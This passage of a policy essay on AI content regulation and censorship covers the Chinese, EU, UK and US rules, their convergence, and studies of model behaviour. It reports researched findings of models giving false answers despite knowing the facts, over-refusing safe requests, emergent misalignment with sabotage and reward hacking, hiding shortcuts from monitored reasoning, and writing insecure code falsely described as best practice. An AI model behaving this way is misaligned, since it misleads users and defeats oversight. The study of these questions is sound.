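However, a model that learned mostly from censored text might give a false answer without being dishonest, because it has not learned the correct one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested for this in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They compared the models' answers to 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, with more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model. They chose questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so the scores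 do not show how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3 model each question ten times, and credited it with a fact if its answers stated that fact correctly more often than they contradicted it. They then trained the model further to be honest, using examples unrelated to the sensitive subjects, and the share of facts it produced rose from 26% to 73%. The new examples did not include the missing facts, so the model must already have contained them.

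The Qwen3 models could also identify many of their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as if another model had written it, the Qwen3 models judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored American model did. Asking a model whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

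Extra training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, so some of the improvement may have come from weakening the earlier censorship training rather than from teaching honesty. This doesn't change the main finding, since the facts were in the model either way. No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed every false answer.

Counting refusals can give a very misleading picture of a model's honesty. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, human reviewers classified answers from four small open-weight models to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 per model. One answer could fall into several categories.

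| Model | Accurate | Chinese government's line | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |

GLM-4 was the only model that refused anything, and by far the most accurate. Measuring censorship by refusals alone would have made it look the most censored. Reviewers agreed less about which answers were evasive than about the other main categories, but this hardly affects the contrast between GLM-4 and Qwen2.5. Both models come from Chinese companies, so operating under Chinese law does not by itself cause a developer's model to give false answers.

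### Why providers refuse too much

A provider that faces fines for unlawful answers but not for needless refusals has a reason to refuse too much, even if the fines are fair. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests about protests, 100 of which would lead to an unlawful answer. Each unlawful answer does $1,000 of harm and costs the provider $1,000 in expected fines. Refusing a lawful request costs the user $1 in lost help but the provider only five cents, since few people leave over one refusal.

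The provider could answer everything, refuse everything or use a filter. A moderate filter stops 90 of the 100 unlawful answers and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful requests. A strict filter stops 99 but wrongly refuses 15% of lawful requests.

| Policy | Unlawful answers | Lawful requests refused | Cost to the provider | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
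| Moderate filter | 10 | About 10,000 | About $10,500 | About $20,000 |
| Strict filter | 1 | About 150,000 | About $8,500 | About $151,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,900 | About $50,000 | About $1 million |

The strict filter saves the provider about $2,000 but increases total harm by about $131,000. The fine equals the harm of an unlawful answer, but the provider bears only a twentieth of the harm of a needless refusal. A charge of two cents for each needless refusal would make the moderate filter cheaper for the provider.

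These figures are invented, and competition between chatbots could make refusals cost more than five cents. The incentive to refuse is stronger where users have few alternatives. China's cap on refusals works somewhat like the two-cent charge, but a company chooses the questions for its own test.

A provider may refuse more than a censoring government wants. Liu and colleagues describe research suggesting that authoritarian governments tolerate some criticism because it reveals corrupt officials and public grievances. A provider gains nothing from that information and risks a penalty for each mistake, so refusing broadly may be cheaper than trying to allow only the criticism the government tolerates.

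Over-refusal also occurs without such a law. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political requests with negligible malicious intent. In a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of 250 safe prompts. Many of these prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, merely contained alarming words. Bad publicity gives companies much the same incentive as a fine, because a harmful answer can become news and a needless refusal seldom does.

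### Whether dishonesty spreads

Compliance filtering would be a more serious problem for alignment if teaching a model to mislead people about one subject made it less trustworthy on others. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many other areas, gives some reason to worry that it could.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. According to the summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%.

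*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) studied dishonesty in models, such as calling a product completely healthy when the model appeared to believe otherwise. Replacing as little as 1% of ordinary training data with misaligned examples reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

The problem can also arise from realistic training. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's actual training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users and tried to sabotage the researchers' code. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, so a test that used only those would have missed the remaining problems.

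Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from narrow training was broad but uneven across test questions, and they could partly predict it from the model's internal activity before that training. A developer that checks only a few subjects after such training could therefore miss the ones it affected most.

The apparent purpose of the training matters too. When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the users request it for a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Hubinger and co-authors prevented most of the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. These results suggest that teaching a model to say it can't discuss a subject may be fairly safe, because the examples show it following a stated rule. Examples that present falsehoods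 as fact are closer to the original insecure-code training, since both teach the model to deceive its user.

That is only an inference, because none of these experiments trained a model to censor politics. The direct evidence on Chinese models is mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether models in customer service roles would lie when their incentives conflicted with the customer's interests. China's GLM-5.2 almost never lied in most of the eight areas tested, much like Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, lied in many more situations, but so did Llama 3.1, a small American model. If censorship training reliably caused general dishonesty, GLM-5.2 should have lied more often.

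Evidence from inside the models also suggests that political restrictions can remain fairly separate from restrictions on harmful requests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared the internal patterns associated with politically sensitive subjects and with harmful requests, and found them almost unrelated in four of the five models tested. The two kinds of restriction are therefore less likely to share one simple mechanism, though more complex links remain possible. The comparison did not cover honesty.

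A penalty may also teach a model to hide a behaviour, as a mistake at Google suggests. During a small training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning before answering. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task properly. According to Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

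This is only a limited analogy for content rules, which concern what a model tells users. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any released model. But a provider could make a similar mistake by penalising sentences such as "I can't discuss that". The model might learn to leave out the sentence and still withhold the information, replacing an open refusal with a deflection.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

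One experiment suggests that political restrictions may affect work unrelated to politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. It combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system instructions, most of which added an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as its industry or location. It ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

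Without added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. That is an increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, so it was evidently able to do the work. The insecure code is less honest than a refusal. In one example for a bank in Tibet, R1 produced code that did not run and claimed that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". A customer can take a refused job to another model, but may deploy bad code without realising there is a problem.

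The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet, in either direction, about 3% of the time, or about four times in 120 comparisons. But chance does not easily explain why the worst results involved subjects that are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike rated the code with an AI judge, which identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time when compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers.

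CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as one possible cause. Training in the Party's positions may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and this association may have affected its code. But CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the reason.

An alternative explanation is the training data. Hackers have often targeted Tibetan and Uyghur groups, so text that mentions these groups alongside computer code may include an unusual amount of malware and insecure software. A model could learn that association without any political training.

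Two other findings together cast doubt on the theory that censorship training caused the insecure code. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, built by training Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger effects. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that models trained this way almost never reproduced R1's political evasions. If the smaller model learned the insecure code but not the censorship, the two may have different causes. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, only one with political restrictions, and compare their code.

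### Whose values count

Alignment techniques can instil almost any values in a model. The same methods can teach it to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, to avoid the subject of Tiananmen or to meet an American official's idea of neutrality. Ball and Hackemann argue that better alignment methods therefore also give governments and companies better tools for censorship. The two writers consider some uses to be misuse under any definition, such as those that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users.

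One way to choose the values is to follow the law. In a 2025 paper, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that obey their users only within the law. They were mainly concerned with powerful agents in high-stakes settings such as government. A ruler who gives an illegal order today depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse to carry it out. If AI agents replaced them and obeyed every order, that check would disappear.

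Another advantage of following the law is that, in a democracy, it comes from representatives whom people can vote out and from courts that explain their decisions, while the staff of an AI company are unelected. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with. After a later instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

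One objection to making AI obey the law is that some laws are unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask AI to obey every law, and they give core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples of what it should obey. This limit works better in a democracy than under an authoritarian government. Inciting subversion is a serious crime in China, so an AI that obeyed only criminal law could still have to censor political speech there. But if a company's model disobeys laws that the company considers unjust, the company has given itself a power that voters never granted it.

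Ball and Hackemann's human rights test gives companies a more widely accepted standard than their own opinions, though people disagree about how to apply it. Obeying a bad law by staying silent is also easier to justify than obeying it by lying. A librarian who can't legally lend a book can tell readers so, which is better than claiming that the book doesn't exist. Similarly, a model can comply with many speech restrictions by openly refusing to answer. Under China's testing standard, models should refuse certain questions but don't have to invent answers to them.

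The American developer Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude that treats the rule of law as one of many values Claude should weigh. It forbids Claude to help a business act illegally against its own users, for example through unlawful discrimination. But Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to serve as a safeguard if the law allows, or is changed to allow, something terrible. Claude may decline a request without giving a reason, but it must be open about declining and must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. Under these rules, Claude could comply with a ban on a subject by refusing to discuss it, but not by giving a false account.

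The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a simpler rule on legal compliance. The model must not produce illegal content or take illegal actions, and neither users nor the businesses that build on it can override this. The first version, from 2024, acknowledged that deciding which country's laws apply would take more work. The Model Spec also tells models not to mislead users, and says OpenAI will not allow their use for large-scale manipulation. A law requiring a model to deceive the public would therefore put OpenAI's rules in conflict with each other. Anthropic's document gives clearer guidance on unjust laws, but it leaves more to Claude's judgement, which makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict.

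### Restrictions in the weights and in the serving stack

Where a provider puts a legal restriction affects how easily it can correct a mistake. Ball and Hackemann compare the main methods.

| Method | Computing power needed | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
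| System instructions and filters | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

If a court strikes down a content rule, a provider that complied through a filter can remove the filter, while one that trained the restriction into its model has to retrain the model and check for side effects.

Removing a model's political restrictions can have serious side effects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports attempts to remove the internal pattern linked to political sensitivity from four models. Three then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, lost some knowledge along with the restriction, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

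It is less clear which kind of restriction is more transparent. A filter can be very visible, as when Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-Large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A provider can also publish its filtering rules, as xAI did with Grok's system instructions from May 2025. But if the provider keeps the rules secret, outsiders can study the filter only by sending it prompts, and the provider can change the filter overnight.

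Restrictions in a model's weights are difficult to read, but anyone can study them if the provider releases the weights. Casademunt and colleagues showed that Qwen3 held facts it did not state by retraining the model and examining its internals, which they could not have done with a model that runs only on a company's own servers. A restriction is therefore least transparent when it is trained into a model whose weights the company keeps private.

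When a rule differs between countries or may not last, an open refusal from the serving stack usually harms alignment less than training the limit into the model. It tells users that a limit exists, doesn't require the provider to train the model to mislead them, and is easy to remove. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so a permanent limit is an advantage there, and a provider that releases its weights has good reason to build as much protection into the model as it can. China's standard leaves providers less choice because it tests a model's answers before any filter has changed them.

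## Whether the rules are converging

Content rules could converge in three ways. The laws could come to share the same aims, as when several countries decide to protect women from fake nude images. They could also use more similar methods, such as criminal bans, mandatory labels or tests before launch. Finally, the products could become more alike, so that a chatbot gives much the same answer in Paris, Shanghai and Ohio.

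Governments' aims, their laws and companies' practices can converge separately. After the Grok images, governments on several continents agreed that such pictures were unacceptable, but Britain made it a crime to create one, while US federal law punishes only publication. A company may show the same helpline message everywhere to save work, even if only a few places require one.

The table compares the rules in December 2026. A row is "alike" if all four jurisdictions restrict or require roughly the same thing. It is "partly alike" if some share a rule that is weaker or absent in others, and "opposed" if one jurisdiction requires what another deliberately leaves free.

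| | China | European Union | United Kingdom | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Broad bans and a duty to uphold core socialist values | No general ban, but professionals must label deepfakes | No ban aimed at AI, but some false claims about candidates are crimes | No federal ban, but 29 states have election deepfake laws in effect | Opposed |
| Sexual images | Bans obscenity and misuse of a person's image | Bans systems that make intimate images without consent | Bans making such images and supplying tools for it | Bans publishing such images | Alike |
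| Child protection | No virtual partners for minors, and a special mode for them | Bans AI that exploits children's age to cause serious harm | Duties for services children are likely to use, but not for private chatbots | Companion chatbot laws in some states | Partly alike |
| Labelling | Visible labels and metadata, with duties for users too | Marks on all output, labels on deepfakes and some text | No general duty | Marking in California, disclaimers on election deepfakes in 28 states | Partly alike |
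| Disclosure that one is talking to AI | Required of human-like services | Required unless it is obvious | No specific duty | Required of companion chatbots in some states | Partly alike |
| Approval before launch | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence the public | None for ordinary chatbots | None | None | Opposed |

The rules agree most closely on sexual images, although China also bans pornography made by consenting adults. Much of the American column comes from the laws of a few states, so a teenager in a state without a companion chatbot law may have none of the protections listed there. The two opposed rows are connected, because China checks services in advance largely to control political content, while American courts treat requiring official permission to speak as one of the most serious limits on free speech.

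### Scores for laws and for models

Working with four outside experts, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) reviewed six jurisdictions' laws on subjects such as elections, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright, then scored how well each jurisdiction protects free expression in generative AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the EU 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The UK was not included.

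These scores measure how well speech is protected, not how similar the rules are. The EU and the United States are only 2.5 points apart, although the EU requires marks on AI output and US federal law does not. The comparison dates from October 2025, before the EU's labelling duties and China's companion rules took effect.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also scored eight models out of 66 points, using 27 questions about matters such as the company's commitment to free speech, its terms of service and its openness about training. Of the 66 points, 16 depended on how the model responded to 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as reproductive rights and colonial history.

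| Model | Developer's home | Total score | Terms and policies (out of 16) | Response to prompts (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 65.2% | 11 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 60.3% | 4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 58.6% | 7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 58.4% | 4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 | United States | 57.9% | 3 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 45.8% | 4 | 15.2 |
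| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 31.5% | 3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | China | 21.9% | 2 | 8.5 |

Although the total scores divide neatly by country, DeepSeek's responses to prompts scored as well as GPT-5's and better than Claude's. DeepSeek lost most of its points on company policy and transparency. Only Qwen's responses scored far below the rest. Products from different legal systems may already be fairly similar on controversies that are not specific to China, but Pan and Xu found large gaps on questions about Chinese politics.

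Refusals had also become less common since the think tank's 2024 test, and the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had become noticeably more open. No shared law required this, so competition for users is a likelier reason. But a fall in refusals can make models look more open than they are. According to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a given view, and some models wrote a post supporting that view instead 22% of the time.

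### What makes rules and products more alike

Technical standards are probably the easiest part of the rules to share, because file formats are seldom political. A company can attach the same signed C2PA record to every picture its generator makes, which helps it comply with both EU and Californian law. Anthropic already uses C2PA for files from Claude. China specifies its own metadata entry, so a company that sells there must add that as well, but a file can hold both. A shared format does not determine who must add a visible label or when, and it does little for plain text.

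The cost of running several versions of a product also encourages companies to apply one rule everywhere, unless doing so would lose them more money than it saves. Suppose a separate European version of a chatbot costs $5 million a year to maintain. The company would save money by watermarking everything if that lost it $1 million of business elsewhere, but not by banning a popular type of image everywhere if that lost it $50 million.

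Two companies' decisions fit this pattern. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide to comply with EU law, while X said it would block Grok's images of real people in bikinis only where such images are illegal. Switching on a filter for one country also costs a company much less than maintaining a second model.

Legislatures also copy each other. South Korea modelled its AI Basic Act on the EU's law, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, and Brazil has been debating a bill with similar duties for high-risk systems. But a country can borrow a framework and add stricter rules. South Korea bans campaign deepfakes for a period before an election, while the EU only requires deepfakes to be labelled.

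Similar laws may also have separate origins. California and New York had already passed laws requiring reminders when Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* (2025) presented China's draft on companion chatbots as a possible model for the world. The three governments may have been responding to the same problem. A company could comply with all three reminder rules by telling every user, at the start and every two hours after that, that the chatbot is an AI and that it may be time for a break. The company would still need different settings for minors in each place.

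A shared incident can bring about convergence faster than any of this. Within weeks of the first Grok images, authorities in Asia, Europe and the United States had acted, and X had announced limits on editing photographs of real people. The British and EU bans that followed were not yet in force, so X was responding to public anger and older laws. In this case, products converged before the new laws did, and those laws still differ in whom they punish.

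### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules to other countries. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, a Guatemalan company that wants European customers follows EU rules even though Guatemala does not require it to. The de jure form may come later, if the company lobbies its own government to adopt the same rules so that local competitors have the same costs.

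*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) attributes the Brussels effect to companies adopting the strictest regime that applies to them. This explanation cannot hold for content rules in general. If it did, Apple, which has filed an AI service in China, would have to apply China's limits on political content, which are the strictest, to its customers in the United States. The explanation works better for rules that customers hardly notice.

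*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined chatbot companies' privacy policies for the influence of EU law. The EU's 2016 privacy law had clearly influenced the policies, and companies around the world still used its terms. The AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. The study cites a legal commentary that describes this result as a "Brussels Mirage".

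However, a privacy policy is unlikely to show the effects of a labelling law, and the study appeared nine months before the AI Act's transparency duties began. Anthropic's watermark is better evidence, because it applies to users whom EU law does not protect. The large American developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice may make similar changes, though signing does not oblige them to mark content outside Europe.

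When European rules spread through the Brussels effect, products can become more alike without any change in what companies or governments want. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford for treating compliance as evidence that European values deserve to prevail, when a company may only be managing its legal risk. This criticism seems right for the watermark, which Anthropic explained by citing the law.

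### What keeps the rules apart

The First Amendment limits how far American legislatures can follow other countries, but whether it protects AI output at all is unsettled. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe the main arguments. Some scholars say that people have a right to receive information, so restricting a chatbot's answers infringes the reader's rights even if no person wrote those answers. Others reply that a language model produces text automatically, without the human intention that free speech law traditionally protects. The judge in the Setzer case allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive its chatbot's output.

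If courts accept the argument about readers, American law will probably remain far from China's and from some European rules, even where legislators share the same aims. But the First Amendment restrains only governments. A developer can choose to apply a foreign rule to its American users, so products could become more alike even if the laws do not.

China's political requirements are a more lasting obstacle, since no democracy could adopt them without giving up much of its protection for speech. Some critics worry that China is instead exporting its approach to speech. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) warns that it is doing so through initiatives such as its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, and its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The evidence for this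 is thin. The plan refers to safety and shared benefits, and the paper does not name a country that has copied the core-values duty.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama criticise European regulators for objecting to "biased" voting advice from chatbots, and the US government for its policy of buying only models it considers ideologically neutral. They want democracies to reject such demands. Governments with very different constitutions seem to want some influence over chatbots' political answers, though a company can avoid the American purchasing condition far more easily than the Chinese rule.

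### Trade disputes over European and British rules

The US government has also used trade policy against foreign technology rules. In December 2025, its top trade official threatened European companies such as DHL and Spotify unless the EU stopped "harassing" American technology firms. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reports that the threat extended to other countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy". The same week, the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) attributes the suspension to disputes over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and Online Safety Act.

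The pressure continued in 2026. On 14 July, members of Congress objected to a British plan to make public broadcasters more prominent online (House Judiciary Committee, *Congress warns British social media changes are an attack on free speech*, 2026). A week later, a group of lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Services Act and its competition law for large platforms, the Digital Markets Act. They wanted him to use Section 301 of US trade law, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that unfairly burden American business (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

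Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices on 24 July, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The European Commission had fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act the day before, as 冯 (2026) explains in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. That fine, rather than a content rule, prompted the investigation. The Commission had found that Google favoured its own services in search results and restricted what app developers could tell customers. In November, USTR (2026), the US trade representative's office, announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity.

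Content rules are therefore one complaint among several, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the threats. The threats have not stopped new AI legislation. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes has since taken effect, and Britain is consulting on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The threats may have more effect on enforcement, which attracts less attention, or on smaller countries that have yet to legislate. An adviser quoted by 冯 notes that retaliation could fall on exporters with no connection to technology. Those exporters would have a reason to lobby against the rules.

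### Restrictions that cross borders in open-weight models

An open-weight model can carry one country's restrictions abroad without any legislature copying them. Liu and colleagues point out that censorship used to depend on a regulator's power over companies within its borders. China's testing standard encourages developers to put restrictions in the weights, which every copy keeps. Someone running a downloaded model can usually switch off a text watermark, so Chinese political restrictions may spread abroad more easily than the marks required by European rules.

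The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* whether models reflect restrictive speech laws when they answer people in other countries. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address, for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. Five actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones.

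The table gives the refusal rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Weights | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 0% | 0% |

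All three open-weight models refused far more often for the restrictive places, but so did two closed American models. Google's two models behaved completely differently, although both were made under the same laws. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused a request about the king, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of speech, which also suggests that local law is not the whole explanation. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, deliberate restrictions or caution about putting protesters in danger.

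Whatever the cause, an Australian might not be able to get a flyer about the Thai king, even though Thai law does not apply in Australia. The Oversight Board contrasts this with social media companies, which have sometimes blocked a post only in the country that prohibits it. A developer cannot do that with weights that people have already downloaded.

People can also remove such restrictions, with mixed results. Naseh and colleagues found that smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's answers showed almost none of its political evasions, but Rager and colleagues found that some refusals returned in a compressed copy of Perplexity's retrained version of R1.

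These studies tested particular copies, so they do not show what share of users encounter a Chinese restriction or what share of developers remove one. To estimate that, researchers would have to identify the most widely used copies, test each one and weight the results by its number of users. Many restrictions may survive because nobody looks for them. A company that adapts a Chinese model for bookkeeping has little reason to check its answers about Tiananmen, since customers will rarely ask.
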